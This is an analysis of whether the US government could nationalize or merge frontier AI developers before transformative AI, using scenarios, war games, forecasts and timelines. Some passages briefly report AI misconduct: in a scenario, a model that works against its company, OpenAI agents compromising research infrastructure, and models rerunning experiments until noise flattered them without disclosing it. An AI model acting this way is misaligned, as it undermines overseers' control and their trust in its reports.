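China consolidates first. In mid-2026 its leader decides that the country is losing the race and starts to nationalize AI research. At first, companies share only ideas because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of the year they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centres. It takes about a year for all the best researchers to join a group led by DeepCent. Integration is therefore slow even in a story where progress is very fast and the government can give companies orders.

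A jump in AI capability draws in the American government. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2, and the following month briefs officials. They are most interested in the model's hacking ability. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers, leaders of the technology industry, warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president only tightens the security terms in OpenBrain's military contract. Chinese spies then steal the model.

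| Date in the story | What the US government does | Speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, compared with no AI help | Months until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The military hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research | Up to 2 times | About 12 to 14 |
| February 2027 | The president decides against nationalization; after the theft, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team | About 3 times | 10 |
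| May 2027 | OpenBrain's staff must get security clearances within two months | At least 4 times | 7 |
| August 2027 | Officials draft a plan to give rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain | 25 times | 4 |

The last column counts the time to December 2027, when, in one version of the story, AI becomes much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The tenfold speed-up that defines AIR-10 comes in June, so measured against AIR-10, the officials who draft a consolidation plan in August are two months late.

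At that stage, officials would carry out the plan only if the American lead were in danger. They would use the Defense Production Act to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, appears to be working against the company. The government then puts officials on a committee that oversees OpenBrain. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest.

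The story has two endings. In the one where the committee slows development, the government consolidates the industry by using the Act to shut down the leading rivals' AGI projects and having most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. By then, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.

The legal step looks optimistic, because nobody has tested the Act's allocation power on anything like this scale. The scenario's footnotes treat Congress and the courts as too slow, divided or deferential to stop OpenBrain. That may be right about OpenBrain, which has the president's support. But the companies losing their data centres would have strong reasons to sue, and in 2026 judges blocked some of the government's measures against Anthropic within four weeks.

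Other scenarios start later and so skip these problems. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already centralised AGI development, then asks how to make the project safe. Barnett and Scher base their national project partly on Aschenbrenner's account, but they leave how the project would absorb other developers as an open research question.

### The authors' revisions and the events of 2026

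*AI 2027* describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a November 2025 note that this had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. When the scenario came out in April 2025, their median estimates for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of the best human programmer faster and more cheaply, ranged from 2028 to 2030.

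The next month the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a new forecasting model that put full automation of coding several years later than the old one had. An August 2026 update added forecasting methods that use companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their work. In July the group also released *AI 2040: Plan A*, about how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) make clear that it is a proposal, not a revised prediction.

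Setting the whole story in a later year would give officials more time to prepare before the first trigger, but it would not lengthen the ten months between the briefing on Agent-2 and superintelligence. That interval depends on how fast AI improves once it does much of the research. AI 2027 says this stage could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than depicted, so the ten months could be as few as two or as many as fifty. A merger would be hopeless in two months but quite practical in fifty.

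Some of the scenario's events have already happened, some of them earlier than in the story. Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, nine months before OpenBrain holds back Agent-2, and the US government was most concerned about hacking, as in the scenario. The fictional advisers who talk the president out of nationalization also resemble the executives who persuaded Trump to postpone his AI order in May. But in December 2026, when the scenario has China's main developers sharing weights, they were still separate companies. The Pentagon has also spread its work across eight suppliers instead of relying on one, and in June the government forced a company to withdraw models it had already released. Nothing like that withdrawal happens in the scenario.

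The differences matter more for consolidation than the similarities. A president who wants a single project has an obvious place to send everyone else's chips if one company is far ahead. If several are close together, he would have to choose a winner, and the losers would include some of the richest companies in the world.

### How games can make a merger look easy

In a war game, a player can merge three companies just by announcing it. The officials in RAND's exercises only have to recommend a course of action, so the exercises cover recognition and decision but stop before the legal transfer and integration, which would probably take longest. Players don't have to wait for a court or cope with half the researchers resigning.

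The exercises also shorten the time it takes to recognize a crisis. An expert briefs the players, who know they have come to discuss an AI crisis. Real officials would hear the same news alongside reports about Iran and the budget, and some would doubt it.

The options players are given also influence a game's outcome. Players will at least discuss taking over the laboratories if the briefing paper includes it, but few groups will come up with a merger on their own in two hours. The absence of takeovers from RAND's published findings may therefore partly reflect the options its staff wrote.

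Players also bring their own beliefs. RAND deliberately invited people who had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, along with officials from national security agencies. That is sensible, since such people would be involved in a real crisis, but many of them have probably read the same essays about a Manhattan Project for AI. The games and the scenarios can also influence each other. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, and anyone who has read it can bring its consolidation plan to the next exercise. If the games and the scenarios both point to a merger, their agreement is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two.

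War games also have biases that make a government takeover seem less likely. RAND tells players to assume that politics will be much as it is today, which rules out the public panic that might make a takeover possible. Players in a conference room also don't feel the fear they might feel in a real crisis.

### What the exercises can measure

These games and scenarios don't yield probabilities. RAND's researchers choose the crisis, so the number of sessions about a Chinese moonshot isn't evidence of how likely one is. Even if eight out of ten groups recommended merging the developers after a Chinese breakthrough, that would not show whether a real president would agree or whether the merger would work. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Kokotajlo and colleagues do try to predict, but they compare their task to forecasting a third world war.

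Games and scenarios are better at finding gaps that someone could fix beforehand. RAND's players found they didn't know which machines the government could shut down, or how to check a company's claim to have built AGI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to let British testers see its models before deployment, but it counts only releases outside the company as deployment, so Britain never hears about the important models that stay inside. The American review order of June 2026 has much the same gap.

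RAND plans to run the Robot Insurgency scenario again with more developed options, and perhaps with players who can quickly trace the attack. Researchers could study consolidation with a similar game, giving half the groups a finished plan for merging the developers and the other half nothing, then recording whether and when each group first proposed a merger. That would test the prediction that governments act quickly only when a plan already exists. Adding players to represent company heads, senior researchers and a judge would show how many of the mergers were still in place after the second turn.

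## What forecasters and prediction markets expect

Forecasters' estimates of how likely a government is to take control of frontier AI run from about 10 per cent to almost 50. The most careful estimate, an average of 34 per cent, comes from the 2025 IAPS workshop. Most of the others come from websites where anyone can forecast or bet, and fewer than ten people set some of the market prices.

### How the IAPS workshop reached 34 per cent

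IAPS drew up a list of 82 possible participants, invited 26 and ran a three-hour online session for the 11 who accepted. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the government divisions of AI companies.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* explains that the session used the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each person first made an estimate alone and wrote down their reasons. Everyone then saw the others' answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on past technologies and discussed their disagreements before giving a final answer. The organisers averaged the answers rather than asking the group to agree, because a consensus on such a hard question would have given a false sense of certainty.

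Participants were asked to assume that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project built it. The 34 per cent therefore doesn't account for the possibility that China builds it first, or that nobody builds it by then. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28 per cent. Each participant also gave a range they were 90 per cent sure would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range was 11 to 61 per cent.

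The participants divided the 34 per cent among the five forms a government-led project could take. The numbers in brackets show how many people gave each reason.

| Form | Chance | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government would not want to pick a winner (4) | Rivalries would make cooperation difficult (2) |
| Single contractor | 9% | Companies might welcome the money and legal protection (2) | The government would have to pick a winner (2) |
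| Government lab | 4% | It could hire researchers after a ban on private AGI work (1) | Government labs are far behind in chips and talent (4) |
| Nationalized company | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for decisive action (1) | The public and lobbyists would oppose it (3) |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A military adversary's advance could call for a quick response (5) | The public and lobbyists would oppose it (3) |

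The probabilities of the two forms that involve seizing or compelling a company add up to only 7 per cent. A consortium is the most likely form, at 14 per cent, but it could consist of just two laboratories, so the chance of one that includes all the leading developers is presumably lower.

Timing was one of the main reasons for doubt. Four participants argued that AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had carried out a plan. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role. Three thought it would probably acquire the system only after a company had built it and its importance was obvious. Such a late acquisition would not count as a government-led project under the workshop's strict definition.

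The 34 per cent therefore combines judgments about whether the government would want such a project and whether it could start one in time. Someone who thought a takeover was almost certain but would come a year too late would give the same low answer as someone who thought it would never happen.

Participants also estimated a 46 per cent chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would run a government-led project if there was one. The policy experts put this at 53 per cent and the forecasters at 40. Military control would probably slow integration because staff would need security clearances.

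### Thirty-five past technologies

The organisers had collected data on 35 American innovations, such as the computer and the atomic bomb, and checked whether a government-led project had produced each one. They sorted the innovations into five overlapping classes that might also include AIR-10.

| Class | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects, costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
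| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies, with beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies, with uses across the economy | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

Participants could use an online tool to combine these records. It used a simple regression to estimate how much belonging to each class changes the chance of government leadership, then made a prediction for AIR-10. Users could give more weight to the classes they found most relevant. With equal weights, the tool gave a 59 per cent chance of a government-led project, with a 90 per cent interval from 21 to 88 per cent.

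That figure is high because, with equal weighting, the history of expensive projects counts as much as the history of AI. The government led most of the innovations in three of the five classes, and the high figures for those classes outweigh the low figure for AI.

The megaprojects are probably a poor guide. Governments have often led very expensive projects because nobody else could pay for them, but private investors are already paying for frontier AI. The dataset also leaves out projects that failed.

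Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, and three of them mentioned the megaprojects as a reason. But most of the changes were small, and participants who started with higher estimates than the others nearly always finished with higher estimates too. The initial forecasts accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the final ones. The average width of the participants' ranges hardly changed, from 49 percentage points to 50.

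Participants disagreed mostly about how a future government would behave under pressure, and three hours of discussion could not settle that. But the two most sceptical participants became less certain, and one widened their range from 2 to 16 per cent to 0 to 35 per cent.

The workshop's organisers warn that the true uncertainty could be even wider than the ranges suggest. They found only two studies supporting the accuracy of this kind of exercise over decades.

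### A lower count of government inventions

A separate base-rate study puts the US government's share of important innovations at 28 per cent, less than half the tool's figure of 59 per cent. The study counts 7.7 of 27.5 innovations between 1886 and 2023 as government-controlled, using fractions where several parties shared control. It defines control as making at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The two datasets are not independent, because Bill Anderson-Samways co-wrote the workshop report and also collected most of the cases in the base-rate study.

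The choice of cases explains much of the gap. The base-rate study includes inventions made abroad or by several countries together, and the US government controlled few of those. The workshop's data leaves out these inventions and adds a class for megaprojects, which has the highest share of government leadership.

The base-rate study found that the government controlled 35 per cent of innovations during wars and the Cold War, and 19 per cent in peacetime. The government controlled 38 per cent of projects that would cost at least a billion dollars today, relative to the size of the economy, and 24 per cent of cheaper ones. Adjusting for the high cost of AI and for international tension raises the overall estimate to 30 or 31 per cent, which is close to the workshop's average. The study has so few cases, however, that reclassifying two or three could remove most of the differences between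 these groups.

One critic objected that the study treats the airplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers worked privately, although American aircraft makers later built warplanes for the government. The critic also complained that the study's list of inventions mixes broad fields, such as nanotechnology, with single laboratory experiments. The study's author replied that the classifications are rough but reasonable on average, and that nobody knows which stage of AI development will be decisive.

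The critic then pointed out that by the Wright brothers standard, AI would already count as private, because the inventors of neural networks worked with little government involvement. This is a serious problem for using the data to predict a takeover. Private companies have already built frontier AI, so the most relevant figure would be how often the government took over a technology that others had invented, as the Navy did with radio in 1917, but neither dataset measures that.

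### What the public forecasts ask

Metaculus, a website that combines probabilities submitted by its users, has a question on whether the research group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project (*Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, 2021). A companion question is about whether the group will belong to a nationalized organisation. Neither question names a country, so a Chinese state project could count. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) is more directly about a takeover. It covers any American AI company or project through 2028.

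In Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, people bet play money, called mana, on whether this will happen before 2030, and the price is their combined estimate of the chance. "Control" means dominant, even if incomplete, managerial authority over the company or its main models. Examples include officials holding a majority of board seats, an agency seizing or copying OpenAI's models, and the government forcibly shutting the company down. Ordinary contracts and voluntary cooperation by OpenAI would not count.

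Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* uses the same rules. When a trader asked whether forcing Anthropic into a national project would count, the market's creator leaned towards yes.

A shorter-term Manifold market, *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, also counts the power to override the company's leaders on developing or deploying models as control. That wording nearly describes the June 2026 directive, which made Anthropic withdraw two models it wanted to sell. Whoever resolves the market would have to decide whether a restriction lasting less than three weeks amounted to control of the company.

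Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* separates "hard" from "soft" nationalization. Nationalization is hard if the federal government acquires majority ownership and voting rights, or exercises comprehensive control. Signs of this control include choosing the executives, making all staff federal employees, and owning and classifying the company's research.

For soft nationalization, a company must come under at least two of three kinds of federal control:

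- Over management, for example through permanent officials inside the company with broad oversight, or two voting board seats.
- Over operations, for example through licences for large training runs, approval of foreign customers, or mandatory security clearances for researchers.
- Over finances, for example through more than 25 per cent of the voting shares, special shares with a veto, or compulsory profit-sharing.

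The June directive temporarily resembled only one kind of control, a requirement to approve foreign customers. The 5 per cent stakes that Sam Altman suggested would count as financial control only if they came with a veto or compulsory profit-sharing. Washington could therefore gain a lot of influence over a developer without this market resolving Yes.

Manifold's market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* is based on Aschenbrenner's prediction. One of its conditions is that a core team of at least 200 researchers moves to a secure location.

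| Forecast | Readings | People and volume at the last reading |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: government project develops the first AGI | 11.2% (October 2025) | 94 forecasters |
| Metaculus: nationalized organisation develops the first AGI | 12% (end of 2024) | 69 forecasters |
| Metaculus: US control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% (November 2025) | 82 forecasters |
| Manifold: US control of OpenAI before 2030 | 37% (November 2024), 30% (April 2025), 21% (February 2026) | 88 traders, 21,000 mana |
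| Manifold: US control of Anthropic before 2030 | 22% (September 2024), 23% (September 2025), 23% (April 2026) | 23 traders, 2,300 mana |
| Manifold: US functional control of Anthropic by the end of 2027 | 14% (April 2026) | 4 traders, 150 mana |
| Manifold: hard nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 | 47% (September 2025) | 9 traders and 8,274 mana across all the companies |
| Manifold: soft nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 | 78% (September 2025) | As above |
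| Manifold: "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029 | 40% (December 2024), 35% (January 2025) | 42 traders, 9,002 mana |

All these readings date from before the June directive and the summer's testing incidents.

### Did traders change their minds about OpenAI?

Traders on Manifold gave a takeover of OpenAI before 2030 a 37 per cent chance on 30 November 2024 and a 21 per cent chance on 1 February 2026. The figure would have fallen somewhat even if nobody had changed their mind, because less time was left. Converting both figures into annual chances shows how much of the fall this explains.

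Suppose the chance of a takeover is the same every year. If *p* is the chance of a takeover before the deadline and *T* is the number of years left, the annual chance *r* is:

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

The annual chance fell from about 9 per cent in November 2024, when about 5.1 years were left (1 − 0.63^(1/5.1)), to about 6 per cent in February 2026, when about 3.9 years were left (1 − 0.79^(1/3.9)).

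If the annual chance had stayed at its 2024 level, the price in February 2026 would have been about 30 per cent. So the passing of time explains about seven points of the 16-point fall, and lower expectations explain the other nine. Time explains even less if traders expected most of the risk to come in the last few years before 2030, when AI would be more capable, as they may have.

The probability on Manifold had already dropped to 30 per cent by April 2025. A new administration had taken office that January and ended the reporting rules for large training runs, which may have made a takeover seem less likely. The February figure came just before the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

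That dispute apparently had no lasting effect on Manifold's market on a takeover of Anthropic, where the probability was 23 per cent in both September 2025 and April 2026. Since less time was left by April, the same probability implies a slightly higher annual chance. But one trader had offered to bet 3,000 mana against a takeover if the probability reached 25 per cent. That was more than the total ever traded in the market, so the offer could have kept the probability down whatever the other traders thought.

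### Would a takeover stop at one company?

Most of these questions concern a single company or any company, so they don't show whether traders expect the government to merge developers. The market on hard nationalization gives some evidence, because it has a separate price for each company.

In September 2025 traders on Manifold put the chance of a government takeover at 21 per cent for OpenAI, 25 for Anthropic, 19 for Google DeepMind, 30 for xAI and 39 for some other frontier company. They put the chance of at least one takeover at 47 per cent. If the takeovers were independent of each other, it would have been about 80 per cent. The market's much lower figure suggests that traders expected takeovers to happen together.

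The five separate chances add up to 1.34, so the prices imply an average of 1.34 takeovers, counting the "other" category as one company. Dividing this by 0.47, the chance of at least one takeover, gives an average of nearly three if any happen. If the prices were reliable, they would suggest that hard nationalization, if it happened, would probably spread across much of the industry.

But only nine people had traded, and they may never have compared the prices this way. Nationalizing three companies also would not necessarily merge them.

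### The June jump in equity-stake prices

People bet real money in Polymarket's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* A stake counts only if the government completes the purchase or announces a binding agreement by 31 December 2026. On 15 May 2026, the market price implied a 13 per cent chance for OpenAI and 19 per cent for Anthropic. People had traded only $1,150 on OpenAI and $899 on Anthropic.

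Early in June, after Bernie Sanders and Trump had both raised the idea of public stakes, the market-implied chance of a government stake in OpenAI jumped 46 points to 64 per cent, according to *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*, an article from Prediction Hunt, a website that follows prediction markets. The article attributes the jump to statements by Trump, Sanders and Altman. A second Prediction Hunt article, *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% on Bipartisan Push for US Ownership* (2026), gives a higher starting price, so the size of the jump is uncertain. It also warns that the "convergence" might be no more than parallel press conferences.

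By 14 July Polymarket's price implied only a 16 per cent chance that the US government would take a stake in OpenAI, according to Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?*, which republishes Polymarket's listings. Less than two weeks earlier, news had emerged that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, as covered in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Traders had good reason to be sceptical, because the market had less than six months left and such a deal would probably require an act of Congress, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026).

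The June price seems to have reflected excitement about the idea more than the chance that the government would acquire shares in time. The total amount traded on OpenAI at Polymarket grew by at most a few hundred dollars between mid-May and mid-July, so very little money could have moved the price a lot.

Even more oddly, Polymarket's traders in both May and July thought a government stake in Anthropic was more likely than one in OpenAI. But FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that analysed contracts on the rival exchange Kalshi, noted in June that Anthropic did not seem to be in talks with the government. It also said Anthropic had plenty of private capital, and so had less need to accept the restrictions that might come with government money.

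Even an accurate price for an equity stake would be weak evidence about state control, since a small shareholding would settle the contract.

Commentary has also moved the play-money markets. On Manifold, the estimated chance of a government takeover of OpenAI rose by 15 percentage points on 4 June 2024, the day Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. The essay may have given traders a convincing new argument, but the government had not acted.

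### Why the estimates differ

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement. A market that counts copying a model's weights as control should have a higher price than one that requires majority ownership. But the workshop's average was about three times as high as the forecast on the Metaculus question about government projects, even though the workshop used a stricter test and considered only the United States, both of which should have made its estimate lower.

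The 11 participants may have known more about how the government works, or been more inclined than most people to expect it to act. The policy experts among them gave the highest estimates. The historical data also raised most participants' answers a little. Metaculus users may also be thinking of a system that counts as AGI but is less advanced than AIR-10, which would probably arrive sooner and leave the government less time to organise a project.

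In July 2025, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) put the chance of a government developing transformative AI first at a similarly low 15 per cent, and that of a for-profit group at 76 per cent. The chances for all the listed types added up to 106 per cent, so the forecasts were not fully consistent.

In autumn 2025 Metaculus gave a 20 per cent chance that the US government would take control of any AI company before 2029, while Manifold gave a 47 per cent chance of hard nationalization by 2030. This larger inconsistency is hard to explain by definitions, because hard nationalization is a demanding test, and the extra year can't account for it. The Metaculus figure deserves more weight because 82 people contributed to it, compared with nine for Manifold's.

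People also have little reason to correct a price when they must wait years to be proved right. A trader who thinks the chance of nationalization is far too high must commit play money (mana) until 2030 and can win only more of it. The Metaculus question about the first AGI opened in 2021 and might not have an official answer until 2099. Some forecasters probably answered once and never updated their forecast.

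Together, these figures support only a rough estimate. Most of the better-supported ones are consistent with a 10 to 40 per cent chance that the US government takes command of at least one frontier developer before transformative AI arrives. State consolidation is probably less likely, because it would have to cover the other developers too.

### Forecasts that depend on a trigger

Almost none of these questions are about what the government would do after a particular event. The workshop's question is conditional on AIR-10 arriving by 2035, but not on a war, an accident or a Chinese breakthrough before then.

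Forecasters can give the same overall chance of a takeover while expecting very different things. Suppose a takeover could happen only after a major crisis. A 20 per cent chance of a takeover could then mean an 80 per cent chance of a crisis and a 25 per cent chance that the government responds by taking control, or a 25 per cent chance of a crisis and an 80 per cent chance of a takeover afterwards. Officials usually find another solution in the first case, but in the second a takeover is the normal response and companies should prepare for one as soon as a crisis begins.

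A forecasting site could ask directly how the US government would respond to a Chinese lead. For example, if a Chinese model outperforms every American model on an agreed set of tests before 2029, will the government put two or more American developers under one authority within 12 months? A second question could allow 24 months. The difference between the two forecasts would show how much of the doubt was about speed. If no Chinese model outperformed the American ones before 2029, the site could cancel both questions and return any bets.

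## Comparing government response times with AI timelines

How long a government has to act depends mainly on when AI can do AI research without people, because progress could then speed up sharply. In November 2026, one prominent group of forecasters expected this in 2027, and OpenAI was aiming for March 2028. But AI did badly when researchers tested whether it could invent a new method by itself.

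### How much of the research AI already does

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028. FutureSearch (2026) gave a 43 per cent chance that the announcement would meet a stricter milestone, which requires the intern to be autonomous.

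The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that work through a task step by step. In October they finished, without human intervention, an estimated 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

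Anthropic, using a different measure, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. An index of test results was growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

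Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

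GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better, and neither write-up explained this properly. Two newer models probably had the paper in their training data but still didn't fully match its results. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

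Epoch used only one paper, so another topic might have suited the models better. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and warns that most tests cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

These results are compatible with METR's. Epoch tested whether AI could do research without people, but AI can double a laboratory's speed by writing code, running experiments and fixing faults while people still supply the ideas. So a government could face much faster progress well before any developer had a fully automated researcher.

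### When AI might take over

The shortest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world but no AI.

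| Source | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Company goal of March 2028 |
| FutureSearch, October 2026 | Google DeepMind reports that a model has crossed its thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research | About 31% before the end of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, as defined above | Likely in 2027 |
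| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

These milestones all differ from AIR-10, a tenfold speed-up of algorithmic research. METR's figure of about two measures how fast finished models improve, which also depends on computing power, so it doesn't represent a fifth of the progress to AIR-10. Doubling that rate may require a much larger increase in what researchers can do.

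Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's findings. But they named METR's assessment as the biggest reason they changed their minds, so their forecast shares its weaknesses. They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the true factor were 1.4 and AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up, AI alone would account for a factor of only 1.3.

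The group's forecasts have also moved a lot in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had hardly changed. Less than three months later, the group brought them forward sharply. Officials can reasonably treat 2027 as a serious possibility, but they should expect the date to move again, perhaps later.

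### How fast progress could be after that

Estimates of the next stage vary even more. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives about a year after November 2026 if there is a "software-only singularity". This means that AI keeps improving its own software, each improvement speeds up the next, and no extra chips are needed.

In *AI 2027*, about a year passes between the full automation of coding and superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that real progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, their preliminary figure for the pace was 75 per cent. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would lengthen the transition unless automation made up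 for it.

The IAPS workshop paper, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, suggests that AI could do nearly all remote work within a few years of automating AI research, but notes that experts disagree about whether progress would be that fast. Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck, and thinks a shortage of computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

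### Four actions and four warning times

A trigger in December 2026 would leave governments about a year to act if the AI Futures Project is right. They would have about three years if OpenAI meets its 2028 goal and the next stage takes a year or two, and ten years if a sceptic is right. They might have only three months if the trigger came when AI was already doing most of the research.

| Action | Measured time | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
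|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model | Hours after an order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take legal control | 1 to 266 days after the trigger | Only if a law is ready or Congress acts within weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merge teams | About 8 months for Google's laboratories; 33 months from Sputnik until NASA received the Army's rocket team | No | Only if everything before integration takes four months or less | Yes, with little to spare in the slowest case | Yes |
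| Build new capacity | 4 months for one data centre; 10 months to 6 years for crash programmes | No | A data centre on a prepared site | Data centres, but perhaps not chip factories or power lines | Yes |

These times come mostly from attempts that succeeded, so they are probably too optimistic.

Stopping a model fits every column in the table, but here it means only cutting off customers' access. The June 2026 directive did this to two Anthropic models within hours, but it did not order the company to stop training new ones.

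OpenAI restricted its own training after discovering on 20 July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other research continued.

On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it moved work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. But OpenAI's researchers found other work for the chips, and use by other kinds of model rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

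A government that stopped one dangerous model could therefore gain very little time. To delay transformative capability, it would have to limit what developers did with all their computing power. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the technical and legal means to do this in advance, which they call an "Off Switch". They do not specify which computers officials would have to monitor once a halt began.

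### A simple model of the timing

The table assumes that a trigger has already happened and that the government decides to act. A small model can add the chance that it never acts, or acts too late. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which the government imposes control, *L* the years it then needs for integration, and *T* the years until AI crosses the chosen threshold. To finish in time, the government must impose control during the first *T* − *L* years. With a constant rate, the chance that it does so is:

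P = 1 − exp(−h(T − L)) if T is greater than L, and zero otherwise

Manifold's prices in February 2026 implied an annual chance of close to 6 per cent that OpenAI would be taken over, so this example uses *h* = 0.06. If the threshold is three years away and integration takes one year, the exponent is −0.06 × 2 = −0.12, and the chance of finishing in time is about 11 per cent. If integration takes two years, the chance is about 6 per cent. All these inputs are illustrative. The market covered control of only one company, so the rate for merging several would probably be lower.

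| Years to threshold | Integration takes 6 months | Integration takes 1 year | Integration takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 years | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| 10 years | 43% | 42% | 38% |

Faster integration makes a large difference if the threshold is three years away but hardly any if it is ten years away. With ten years left, the outcome depends mainly on whether the government ever decides to act.

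Nobody knows *T*, so a fuller estimate would average over several possible values. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the threshold is one year away, a 30 per cent chance that it is three years away and a 20 per cent chance that it is ten. If integration takes one year, the chance of finishing in time is about 12 per cent. About 70 per cent of that chance comes from the ten-year case, although it is the least likely. A government that plans only for long timelines is therefore preparing for the cases in which it is already most likely to finish in time.

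### Where the model goes wrong

The rate could rise sharply after a trigger. Suppose the threshold is three years away, and the rate is 0.06 for the first year, after which an incident raises it to 0.6. If integration takes one year, the incident raises the chance of finishing in time from 11 per cent to almost 50. If integration takes two years, the chance stays at 6 per cent, because integration would have to start before the incident to finish in time.

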